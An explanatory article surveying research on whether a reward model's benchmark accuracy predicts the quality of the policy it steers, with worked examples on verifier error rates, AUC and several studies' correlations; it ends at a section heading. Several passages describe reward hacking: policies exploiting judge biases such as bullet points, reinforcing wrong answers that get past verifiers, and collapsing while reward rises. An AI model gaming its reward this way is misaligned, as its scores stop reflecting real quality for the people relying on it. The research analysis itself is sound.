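# Does a reward model's accuracy predict the quality of the policy it steers?

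## How a reward model steers a policy and what its accuracy measures

Developers often improve a language model's outputs by grading them with a second model, then using the grades to train the first model or choose among its samples. This is called steering, and the model being steered is the policy. On problems with right and wrong answers, researchers also call the policy the generator or the solver. A reward model gives each output a score. A verifier labels each output correct or incorrect, and can be an ordinary program, a trained model or a prompted language model. A judge is a language model that gives its verdict or preference in text.

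The direct way to choose a reward model is to train a policy with each candidate and compare the policies, but Frick, Li and colleagues call this "prohibitively expensive and time-consuming" in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train a policy against a model of human preferences.) According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the result also depends on the training algorithm, the compute and various smaller settings, as well as on the reward model. When a policy turns out badly, developers cannot tell whether the reward model or the optimisation was at fault, as Wen, Lou and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024). So developers usually measure each reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set and choose the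 one that scores highest.

This shortcut works only if accuracy on the test set predicts the quality of the policy, which it may not always do. *R-Align* (2026) compares two language models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, as reward models. They performed about equally on three standard benchmarks. When each was used to train a policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests. One pair of models cannot establish how common this is, but it shows that reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce policies of very different quality.

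### One problem, two ways of steering

Suppose a policy is asked how many positive divisors 360 has and writes ten solutions. Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, the correct method is to add one to each exponent and multiply the results, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. Three of the solutions reach 24. The other seven are wrong, some because they multiply the exponents without adding one and get 6.

Selection uses the reward model to choose among the policy's outputs without changing the policy. In best-of-N, the system draws N outputs and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose that three of ten solutions to a problem are right, and that the reward model ranks a tidy but wrong solution ending in 6 first, the three right ones next and the other six wrong ones last. It has then ordered 18 of the 21 pairs of right and wrong solutions correctly, an accuracy of 86%, but the user still receives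 the wrong answer, 6.

In resampling until acceptance, the system draws solutions one at a time until the verifier accepts one. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this method under its older name, rejection sampling. The probability that the returned answer is correct equals the probability that a solution is correct given that the verifier accepts it. The average number of draws is one divided by the probability that the verifier accepts a draw.

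Policy gradient changes the model itself. It is a family of reinforcement learning methods that raise the probability of outputs scoring above the policy's average and lower the probability of the rest. In the widely used variant GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), whose formula Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, set out, each output in a group gets an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

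With a perfect verifier, three of the ten solutions get a reward of 1 and seven get 0. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each correct solution has an advantage of +1.53 and each wrong one has −0.65. Training then shifts the model's weights to make solutions like the three correct ones more likely. If the verifier also accepts one of the solutions ending in 6, the mean rises to 0.4, the four accepted solutions each get +1.22, and the other six each get −0.82. The update treats the accepted wrong solution the same as the three correct ones, so training reinforces it just as strongly. In the next round, the verifier grades outputs from a slightly different model. Outputs sampled from the current policy are called on-policy outputs, and they keep changing under policy gradient but not under selection.

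Most training runs also hold the policy near its starting point. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the usual objective as

average score − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the original and λ sets the price of moving. This gives a neat link between the two ways of steering. For a reward that only says accept or reject, Dorner and colleagues prove that as λ shrinks towards zero, the best possible policy produces the same distribution of outputs as resampling the starting policy until acceptance. In that idealised case the same ceiling applies to both. But the theorem describes the optimum, and real training may never reach it or may settle elsewhere. With no penalty at all, every policy whose outputs the verifier always accepts is equally good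 by the objective, including one that has found a single wrong answer that gets through every time.

### Where the scores come from

Three sorts of grader appear in this research, and they fail in different ways.

Preference reward models learn from pairs of outputs in which a person or an automatic method has marked one as better. The usual training method fits the Bradley-Terry model, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give in this form:

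P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r is the score. If A scores one point above B, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 73%; if A scores two points above B, it is 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves them unchanged. A preference reward model therefore has no natural threshold between acceptable and unacceptable outputs, so anyone who wants to classify outputs this way must choose one.

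Reference-based checkers check an output against a trusted reference, either an answer key or a set of tests that a program must pass. The comparison may use a simple rule or a language model. In the 360 example, the checker looks for 24, and it typically errs by rejecting a right answer in an unexpected format. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors, cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

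Judges without a reference answer are given only the problem and the proposed solution. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) prompts its judges to act as a teacher marking a student's work, reason step by step and finish with "correct" or "incorrect". Such a judge has to work out whether 24 is right, and it may make the same mistake as the solver.

Most research on how benchmark accuracy relates to the trained policy, and on why an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly, is about preference reward models. Experiments on false positives during training mostly use graders, including language models, that check answers against a reference. Comparisons of solving with judging use judges without a reference answer, because a judge with the answer key needs little of the solver's skill. A result about one type of grader may not apply to another. The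 range of policies is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and few go above 32 billion parameters.

### What the measures count

Every measure of accuracy compares the reward model with a gold reward, the trusted measure of quality that the reward model is meant to approximate. For a maths problem, the gold reward can simply be whether the final answer is right. Nobody can write down a gold reward for helpfulness or style, so experimenters such as Wen and colleagues use another reward model instead.

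Ranking accuracy is the share of output pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the gold reward. In the notation of Razin and colleagues, lightly simplified, a pair (y, y′) counts as a success when

sign(r(y) − r(y′)) = sign(g(y) − g(y′))

where r is the reward model's score and g the gold reward. The result depends on where the pairs come from. A benchmark usually draws them from a mixture of other models, while during training the reward model meets only on-policy outputs, so the two accuracies can differ. Formats differ as well. In *RewardBench 2* the reward model must, for most of the test, pick the one good output among four, so guessing earns 25%, against 50% on pairs. A score of 70% therefore means different things on the two kinds of test.

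For verdicts on single outputs, two error rates do most of the work. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right outputs that it rejects, and one minus that is the true positive rate (TPR). Write p for the policy's own accuracy. Then, following the definitions of Lu and colleagues:

- verdict accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)
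- precision = p × TPR ÷ (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)
- verifier gain = precision − p

Verdict accuracy is the share of all outputs that the verifier judges correctly. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Verifier gain is the predicted maximum that resampling until acceptance can add to the policy's accuracy. Lu and colleagues checked this prediction against actual resampling. All three formulas contain p, so none of them describes the verifier alone.

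AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that dependence, at least on its face. It is the chance that a verifier scores a random success above a random failure. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) gives the full formula, in which a tie counts as half:

AUC = P(success scores higher) + ½ × P(equal scores)

An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. On a single problem, AUC is ranking accuracy over pairs of one right and one wrong solution. Across many problems, it can overstate how well the verifier tells good solutions from bad ones on any given problem, because the verifier may raise its AUC by giving high scores to easy problems. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found some of this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. AUC was 0.79 over the pooled solutions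 but 0.75 within tasks.

Even a correctly measured AUC has limits as a guide to selection. Dorner and colleagues show that for best-of-2, AUC and the policy's accuracy together determine the improvement exactly. As N grows, the result depends increasingly on the highest scores, where a few confident mistakes can decide it, as the tidy solution ending in 6 did above. In their experiment on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, Qwen3-1.7B wrote the solutions and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B served as verifiers. The two verifiers performed equally well at small numbers of samples but clearly differed at larger ones.

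### The same verifier with two solvers

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a solver is right 30% of the time, then out of 100 answers the verifier accepts 27 of the 30 right ones and 14 of the 70 wrong ones, so 66% of the answers it accepts are right. It judges 83 of the 100 correctly, by accepting 27 right answers and rejecting 56 wrong ones. If the solver is instead right 80% of the time, the verifier accepts 72 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and judges 88 of the 100 correctly.

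| | Solver right 30% of the time | Solver right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20% | 20% |
| AUC of the verdicts | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Verdict accuracy | 83% | 88% |
| Precision | 66% | 95% |
| Verifier gain | 36 points | 15 points |

With the stronger solver, the same verifier is more accurate but less than half as useful, measured by how much resampling can add. Its accuracy rose because it judges right answers more accurately than wrong ones, and the stronger solver produces more right answers. A verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would instead drop from 87% to 82% accuracy on the same two solvers. The gain from resampling shrank because the stronger solver could improve by at most 20 points.

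Resampling removes about half of the weaker solver's errors and nearly three quarters of the stronger one's, so a developer who cares about the remaining errors could consider the verifier more useful for the stronger solver. For both solvers, the verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 90 ÷ 20 = 4.5. With this verifier, the gain in percentage points rises with the solver's accuracy until the solver is right about 32% of the time, then falls. The gain is 14 points for a solver that is right only 5% of the time.

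These gains are ceilings, and a real system stops after some number of draws. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that draws N answers and submits one of the accepted ones at random, with no acceptance counting as a failure:

success = (a ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s is the chance that the verifier accepts a draw, and a is the chance that a draw is both right and accepted. For the weaker solver, s is 0.41 and a is 0.27. Success is 27% with one draw, 58% with four and 65% with eight, close to the ceiling of 66%. But at least one of eight draws is right 94% of the time. Only a verifier that accepts fewer wrong draws for each right one it accepts can close that gap, because more sampling cannot raise success above the ceiling.

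The arithmetic also treats all problems as equally hard. Suppose instead that the weaker solver always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the others. Precision over all its answers is still 66%, but resampling doesn't help, because every answer to the other problems is wrong and the verifier eventually accepts one. Real sets of problems fall between these two cases. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta, solves problems in the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. The measured solve rates imply 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

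### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The question "Does a better model make a better judge?" can mean several things, and an experiment that answers it in one sense may not answer it in the others.

A clean test of whether a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality holds the starting policy and training method fixed, swaps one reward model for another, and compares the resulting policies. Wen and colleagues ran such experiments and found that accuracy and policy quality were positively but only loosely related. Malik and colleagues add that the best reward model for RLHF depends on the policy it will train, so the top model on a leaderboard may not produce the best policy.

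To test whether solving skill predicts judging skill, experimenters measure how well each model solves problems and how well it judges solutions, which doesn't require training a policy. Strong solvers might turn out to be accurate judges and still do little to improve a particular policy, as the worked example shows. Experimenters can also compare a single model before and after training to see whether learning to solve problems makes it a better judge. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to generate solutions improved little as verifiers, and some got noticeably worse.

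A fixed verifier's measured accuracy can change as the policy improves, because the policy produces the outputs that the verifier grades. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) trained a policy on GSM8K until its success rate rose from 30% to 65%. Over the same training, the AUC of a component that scored only whether the answer was in the required format fell from 0.92 to 0.51, measured against full success on the task. The component still recognised format failures almost perfectly, but the improved policy produced very few of them.

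## How well benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

Wen and colleagues began this line of research in 2024 with an experiment that found a positive but loose link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it steers. They built ten reward models whose accuracy they could control and steered a policy with each. Later studies differ on how strong the link is, and some report that it disappears or reverses.

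### Ten reward models with planted errors

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned all ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, but for each model they randomly flipped a different share of the labels, marking the worse output as the better one. They then used each model in turn as the gold reward and tested the other nine as imperfect reward models, which gave 90 combinations.

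The policy was the same Llama model, steered by best-of-N and by PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common policy gradient method), with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Accuracy and policy quality were both measured on 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, an early and popular benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning.

Ten gold rewards have ten different scales, so the experimenters needed a measure that allows comparison across them. They called it the normalised drop ratio:

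ratio = (G(policy steered by the tested reward model) − G(start)) ÷ (G(policy steered by the gold reward) − G(start))

G is the average gold reward of a policy's outputs, and "start" is the policy before steering. For example, if G is 2 at the start, 6 after steering with the gold reward, and 5 after steering with the tested reward model, the ratio is (5 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2) = 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that the tested reward model improved the policy as much as the gold reward did, 0 means that it did not improve the policy, and a negative ratio means that it made the policy worse.

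Higher accuracy went with a better policy on average. The paper reports this as accuracy being "positively related to policy regret", which could be misread as the opposite because "regret" normally means a loss. Here, the paper uses the ratio as its estimate of policy regret, and a higher ratio is better.

The Kendall correlation between accuracy and the ratio was 0.66 for best-of-N and 0.47 for PPO. This correlation is the share of reward-model pairs that the two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The more accurate of two reward models therefore gave the better policy about 83% of the time with best-of-N and about 73% with PPO, compared with 50% by chance.

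Accuracy was less reliable for identifying the single best reward model. Wen and colleagues ranked the most accurate reward model's policy against the others in each comparison, then averaged the reciprocals of its ranks. The average would be 1 if that policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. It was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO.

These conditions favoured accuracy as a predictor of policy quality, because the ten reward models shared a base model and training data and differed only in how much random error their labels contained. Reward models used in practice also differ in the kind of error they make. One may score long answers too highly and another confident ones, and a policy can learn to exploit either bias.

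A simple model shows why the kind of error matters. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Let d be the variance of the gold reward divided by the variance of the score. Then each point that selection adds to the score brings, on average, d points of gold reward. Wen and colleagues computed the relation between d and accuracy numerically, but it also has an exact form:

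accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√d) ÷ π

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a d of about 0.10, 75% to 0.50 and 90% to 0.90. If all errors were of this kind, accuracy would determine how much of any improvement in the score was real, and two equally accurate reward models would be interchangeable.

When the reward model trained without flipped labels served as the gold standard for output quality, the gold reward hardly fell as best-of-N selection grew stronger. When the model trained with 15% of its labels flipped served as the gold standard, the gold reward eventually declined under nearly every tested reward model, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. Independent noise reduces the benefit of selection but does not reverse it, so the decline suggests that the errors were concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs, which are the ones selection picks.

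### Which prompts and outputs the test uses

In the same experiments, how well accuracy predicted the policy's results depended on the test set. For best-of-N, accuracy on maths prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the policy's results on maths. (Spearman's correlation compares two rankings; 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.) For accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts, the correlation was only 0.24 to 0.34. A developer who wants to select maths solutions should therefore test reward models on maths.

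This advice failed under PPO. Accuracy on maths prompts was the worst predictor of maths results, at 0.15, while accuracy on safety prompts reached 0.31. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence each other during PPO. This is plausible because PPO updates one set of weights used for every prompt, while best-of-N handles each prompt separately. They also had GPT-4o rewrite some of the test prompts, and the more prompts it rewrote, the less well accuracy predicted the PPO results. Best-of-N was less sensitive to rewording.

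Taking a test's outputs from the policy that the reward model will steer did not consistently improve prediction. With outputs from the Llama policy instead of RewardBench's mixture, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. The quality of the outputs mattered more. Prediction was best with pairs of middling and poor outputs for best-of-N, and with pairs of excellent and middling outputs for PPO. PPO moves the policy further than best-of-N does, so the policy soon produces outputs that would have ranked near the top at the start, and a reward model that cannot tell excellent outputs from middling ones can do little to improve it further.

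Testing on five outputs per prompt instead of two also raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO, which is within the reported variation of the two-output test. When the total number of outputs was fixed, more outputs per prompt generally worked better than more prompts. But comparing outputs takes annotators' time, and when the number of comparisons was fixed instead, the advantage shrank quickly for best-of-N and was insignificant for PPO.

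In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) offer one reason why two outputs per prompt may be too few. A judge that scores outputs one at a time may apply different criteria to each. They had Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, write its criteria in two ways: afresh for each output, or once from the prompt alone. Writing the criteria once raised accuracy by 0.3 points on a benchmark with two outputs per prompt, 1.0 point on one with four and 1.5 points on one with six. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so the trend is only suggestive. But training with GRPO requires a judge to score a group of outputs to the same prompt on one scale, and a test with two outputs has little chance of revealing inconsistent criteria.

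### The claim that moderate accuracy is best

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than the most accurate ones. If that were generally true, developers would be wrong to choose the top-ranked model on a leaderboard, even when the leaderboard measures accuracy correctly.

The policies were three sizes of T5, a family of Google models from 2019, each with fewer than a billion parameters. They wrote long answers to factual questions, and separate reward models, built on a text encoder called Longformer, scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. The experimenters varied the reward models' accuracy by stopping their training after anywhere from two steps to several thousand, which gave accuracies of 49–69% for relevance, 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for completeness. They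 then trained the policies with PPO, stopping a run if the policy moved too far from its starting point. For all three qualities, the best policy came from a reward model with accuracy in the middle of the range.

The main problem is that, without a gold reward, three other reward models had to score the finished policies. These were only 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% accurate, about level with the best reward models under test. An evaluator that is wrong in more than a fifth of cases may be too inaccurate to show whether a reward model with 69% accuracy trained a better policy than one with 65%.

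The paradox could also arise by chance. If accuracy made no difference and an experimenter tried ten reward models, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only one time in ten. Chen and colleagues picked out the top-performing runs and plotted them, which exposes their results to this effect. However, they found similar patterns across three sizes of policy and three qualities, which chance alone would be less likely to produce.

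A reward model stopped early can also differ from a fully trained one in the size and spread of its rewards. For relevance, the reward model behind the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one. For factuality, its rewards were higher but less variable, and for completeness they were lower but more variable. The spread of rewards affects how fast a policy learns, regardless of accuracy, so it could explain some of the results. The experiment is another case where the most accurate reward model did not produce the best policy, but it is weak evidence for preferring a less accurate one.

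### How well public benchmarks do

Wen and colleagues made their own reward models, but developers usually choose among existing ones, which differ in data, methods and base models. Several teams that publish benchmarks have checked whether their scores predict policy quality across such models.

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 with results from best-of-N and PPO. Six of the reward models came from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu family as the policy and had been trained on prompts similar to those used in PPO. These six scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.4 on downstream tests. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced policies that averaged only 0.3 points more than those from the other three, although the best policy came from one of the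 top two reward models on the benchmark.

Another group of reward models came from a different model family or had trained on different prompts. They scored well on the benchmark and in best-of-N but lagged in PPO, so for PPO, a mismatch between the reward model and the policy could matter more than several points of benchmark accuracy. This is consistent with the finding that test outputs need not come from the policy, because Wen and colleagues tested only reward models that shared the policy's base model.

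Hu and colleagues describe this benchmark as correlating more strongly with RLHF performance than its predecessor, while *R-Align* cites it as evidence that benchmark scores often fail to predict the trained policy's quality. Both can be true, because the benchmark's scores correlated strongly with best-of-N performance, and a benchmark can improve on its predecessor and still predict PPO results poorly.

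The original RewardBench fared worse. Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between its scores and RLHF results among the top reward models. The correlation could still be positive across all reward models, because the differences among the top ones are small and may partly come from developers tuning their models to the benchmark. Frick and colleagues built a replacement, Preference Proxy Evaluations, with about six outputs per prompt instead of two, and compared it with the results of training. But as *R-Align* points out, that training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of ranked outputs. The comparison therefore did not test how well the reward model scores new outputs from a changing policy, which is a main source of trouble.

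In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) call accuracy on their benchmark "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. The benchmark tests whether a reward model can pick the answer that suits a particular user when both answers are good in general. To validate the benchmark, they used six reward models to steer Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy, and had a larger Qwen model grade the results against each user's criteria.

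The Spearman correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. With only six reward models, it would have to reach about 0.89 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The paper reports narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but these reflect the number of test pairs, about a thousand per category, and don't account for the small number of reward models. The benchmark did better on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, scoring 0.92 and 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.66 to 0.70 for two rival benchmarks. It may therefore help find the best candidates, but "faithful" is too strong a description of the benchmark.

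The best evidence that accuracy predicts policy quality comes from Hu and colleagues. They trained a 4-billion-parameter judge, CE-RM-4B, to write criteria from the prompt and score each output against them. They then used this judge to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO and compared the result with a policy trained with CompassJudger1-32B, an older and much larger judge. They graded the policies on Arena-Hard, where a strong language model compares a policy's answers to difficult user requests with a baseline's.

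| Judge used in training | Average accuracy on five benchmarks | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger1-32B | 56.5 | 75.0 | 13.4 | 27.1 |
| CE-RM-4B | 77.4 | 75.7 | 16.3 | 42.9 |
| CE-RM-4B, average of four scores | 80.2 | 78.3 | 17.6 | 48.0 |

These runs used groups of four outputs. The policies rank in the same order as their judges in every column. The last two rows make the cleanest comparison because they use the same judge. Scoring each output four times and averaging raised accuracy by 2.8 points, and the policy improved on all three tests. But averaging also breaks ties between outputs and makes the scores less noisy, so greater accuracy may not be the only reason for the improvement.

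The size of the accuracy gap did not predict the size of the improvement well. The policy trained with a judge 21 points more accurate than CompassJudger1-32B scored 16 points higher in creative writing than the one trained with CompassJudger1-32B, but only 0.7 points higher on the original Arena-Hard, well within the margin of error. When the experimenters doubled the group to eight outputs, the creative-writing gap shrank to 10 points and the gap on the original Arena-Hard grew to 3. The judges had not changed, so the training settings must account for the difference.

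### Two reward models with the same score

A single accuracy score averages over many kinds of comparison, so two reward models can have the same average but differ in their accuracy on particular kinds. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) show this in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* with models that judge text about images. They took a Qwen3-VL vision-language model, left its weights unchanged, and trained a small scoring layer on top. The layer learned to score a real caption above a copy with a planted error, such as a red fence changed to blue.

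They trained two such layers on different parts of the same data, one where an image-matching program could detect the planted errors and one where it could not. On Multimodal RewardBench, the layers scored 59.7% and 60.3% over the categories used for comparison. On a second benchmark, one layer was better at spotting hallucinations (descriptions of things not in the image), at 78.4% to 72.0%, and the other was better at judging reasoning, at 63.4% to 56.8%. Someone choosing by the first benchmark would have no reason to prefer either layer, but the choice would matter for captions.

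Benchmark rankings also failed to predict best-of-16 results. On 500 hard questions about images, with an 8-billion-parameter model writing the answers, the scoring layer on a 2-billion-parameter model selected a correct answer 77.6% of the time. The scoring layer on an 8-billion-parameter model had a higher score on VL-RewardBench but selected a correct answer 74.0% of the time. An untrained method that picks the answer with the highest probability under the 2-billion-parameter model reached 76.0%.

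Li and colleagues then retrained the scoring layer on the policy's own mistakes. They drew 16 candidates per prompt, labeled them right or wrong with automatic checks, and paired right candidates with wrong ones. For captions, the check looked for objects that were not in the image. Across four caption tests, about 32% of the captions selected by the retrained layer mentioned an absent object, compared with 37% of the policy's default captions. Perfect selection would have lowered this to about 8%. A separate version, tested on caption prompts it had not trained on, improved by nearly as much, 4.1 points.

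Meanwhile, accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. The abstract reports a fall on every reward benchmark, but the detailed results include a slight rise on one, from 53.3% to 53.9%. Accuracy fell because benchmark pairs contain other models' outputs and errors that annotators chose, while the retrained layer had learned to tell this policy's successes from its failures.

This is good evidence that a benchmark can predict the wrong direction of effect for best-of-N, with two reservations. First, the check for absent objects supplied both the training labels and the final measure, so the captions may not be more truthful in other respects. Second, the experimenters used the reward model only to choose among outputs, not to train the policy. When they did train the policy, using DPO, the better labels made no visible difference. Pairs labelled by the automatic checks reduced the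 rate of hallucinated captions from 44.6% to 41.4%, while random pairs reduced it to 41.2%.

In the same work, Multimodal RewardBench could not reliably rank good reward models, but it did identify a very bad one. A scoring layer trained to prefer human captions to the policy's captions scored 36% on the benchmark, well below chance. In best-of-16, it chose worse captions than random selection in all four tests.

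### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

When a judge explains its choices in text, evaluators can also check whether its reasons are sound. *R-Align* gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer offers sympathy and practical advice, and the other gives a clinical account of anxiety. The judge correctly prefers the first, but cites its bulleted list as the reason. This choice counts as correct on a benchmark, but during training the policy could earn the same reward by adding bullets to unsympathetic answers.

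The paper calls this spurious correctness and measures it as the share of correct verdicts whose reasons do not match a reference. It combines this with accuracy in a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right:

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, prepared the reference reasons. For two of the three benchmarks, it received the correct verdict and wrote a justification for it. For the third, HelpSteer3, it condensed the human annotators' reasons. It then picked out the decisive points in each reference and checked whether the judge's explanation mentioned them.

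This measure separated Qwen3-14B from RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed even though the two judges were about equally accurate on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%). Among correct verdicts, 40% of Qwen3-14B's and 59% of RRM-32B's had the wrong reasons, giving fidelity scores of 44.5% and 30.6%.

Across seven judges, each used to train Qwen3-8B, accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's average score on eight tests, depending on the benchmark. For fidelity, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely points fall on a straight line. Much of the gap between the two measures comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Recalculating from the published scores of the other six judges gives correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Accuracy was therefore a fair predictor among the six judges that were versions of Qwen3,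 but it failed badly for RRM-32B, the only judge from outside that family.

Two of the judges were trained from Qwen3-8B with different rewards. The first was rewarded for any correct verdict, and the second only when its verdict was correct and its reasons matched the reference. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of the three benchmarks, but the second judge's fidelity was 4 to 8 points higher. The policy trained with the second judge averaged 59.7, compared with 57.6 for the first. The judges were almost equally accurate, so accuracy cannot explain this gap.

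Training for verdicts alone raised the 8B judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the score of the policy it trained fell slightly, from 58.1 to 57.6. Fidelity doesn't always predict policy quality either. Similar training lowered the 14B judge's fidelity on every benchmark, yet its policy's score rose from 59.1 to 59.4. Both changes in policy score are small and may be noise.

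Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the references and did the matching, so fidelity might partly measure how similar a judge's reasoning is to Gemini's. This is less of a concern because the correlation was still 0.95 on HelpSteer3, where humans supplied the underlying reasons.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar measure, rationale consistency, that relies on human reasons throughout. GPT-5 split human explanations from HelpSteer3 into separate points, such as "this answer exceeds the character limit". The judge under test lists its five most important reasons, and another model matches them with the human points. Each reason can match only one human point, so a vague remark cannot earn credit for several. The score is the average share of human points that the judge found.

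In one example, the user wanted short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. Human annotators preferred the second answer and made four points, including that the first answer exceeded the limit and left out the game's name. OpenAI's o3 also preferred the second answer and made three of the four points. The smaller o3-mini chose correctly too, but it made none of them and instead praised the second answer's emoji and its claim to be under 100 characters. Over the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's consistency with the annotators' points was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 for consistency. Using a different model to match the points made almost no difference to the scores.

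To see whether this affects a policy, Wang and colleagues trained two judges from Qwen3-30B-A3B, one for correct verdicts and one for correct verdicts with good reasons. They then used each judge to train a policy from the same base model. On creative writing in Arena-Hard v2, the first judge's policy scored 62.0 and the second's scored 69.1. On hard prompts they scored 19.1 and 21.2, with overlapping margins of error. But the second judge was also more accurate, by 2 points on one benchmark and 6 on another, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of better reasons from that of better verdicts. The matched 8B judges in *R-Align* provide stronger evidence on this.

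The experiment does show that a judge can become more accurate while its reasons get worse. When the judge was rewarded only for its verdicts, the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, and consistency with human reasons fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The judge had learned simpler cues that gave the right verdict on the training pairs, but those cues may not keep working once a policy starts to optimise for them.

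### Why the results disagree

| Study | Reward models compared | How they differ | Measure of the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Share of random label errors | A reward model of the same kind | Kendall correlation 0.66 (best-of-N), 0.47 (PPO) |
| Chen and colleagues | Many training stages | Length of training | Reward models 70–78% accurate | Best policies at moderate accuracy |
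| Malik and colleagues | 6 from the policy's family | Data and training settings | Downstream tests | 9 points of accuracy, under 1 point of policy quality (PPO) |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Family and size | A language model with each user's criteria | Spearman correlation 0.26 (best-of-N), 0.37 (PPO) |
| *R-Align* | 7 | Size, training and family | Eight standard tests | Pearson correlation 0.22–0.38 |

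Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in how widely their reward models vary in accuracy. The correlation shrinks when the models have similar accuracy, even if the underlying relationship stays the same. In Wen and colleagues' PPO results, the Pearson correlation was 0.64. If their reward models had covered a third of the range in accuracy, with the same scatter in policy quality around the trend, it would have been about 0.27. That is within the range of correlations that *R-Align* found for seven judges whose accuracy on HelpSteer3 differed by less than four points. Studies are therefore more likely to find that accuracy predicts policy quality if they include bad reward models than if they compare only the leading few.

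The kind of error a reward model makes explains cases that a narrow range cannot, such as the collapse under RRM-32B. Random label errors mostly weaken the signal, while a consistent preference for bullet points gives the policy something to exploit, yet both may produce the same number of mistakes on a benchmark. PPO and GRPO are more vulnerable to this kind of exploitation than best-of-N because they can move the policy towards outputs that the benchmark never included. The benchmark is also unrepresentative for best-of-N when the policy's mistakes differ from those in the benchmark, as they did for image captions.

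The results also depend on how each study measures policy quality. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the gold reward and the tested reward models had the same base model and nearly the same training, so they probably failed to penalize some of the same flaws that human readers would notice. Chen and colleagues' evaluators were too inaccurate to distinguish between policies of similar quality. Several of these studies also tested no more than seven reward models, so one unusual model can change the result.

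## Why training can be slow under an accurate reward model

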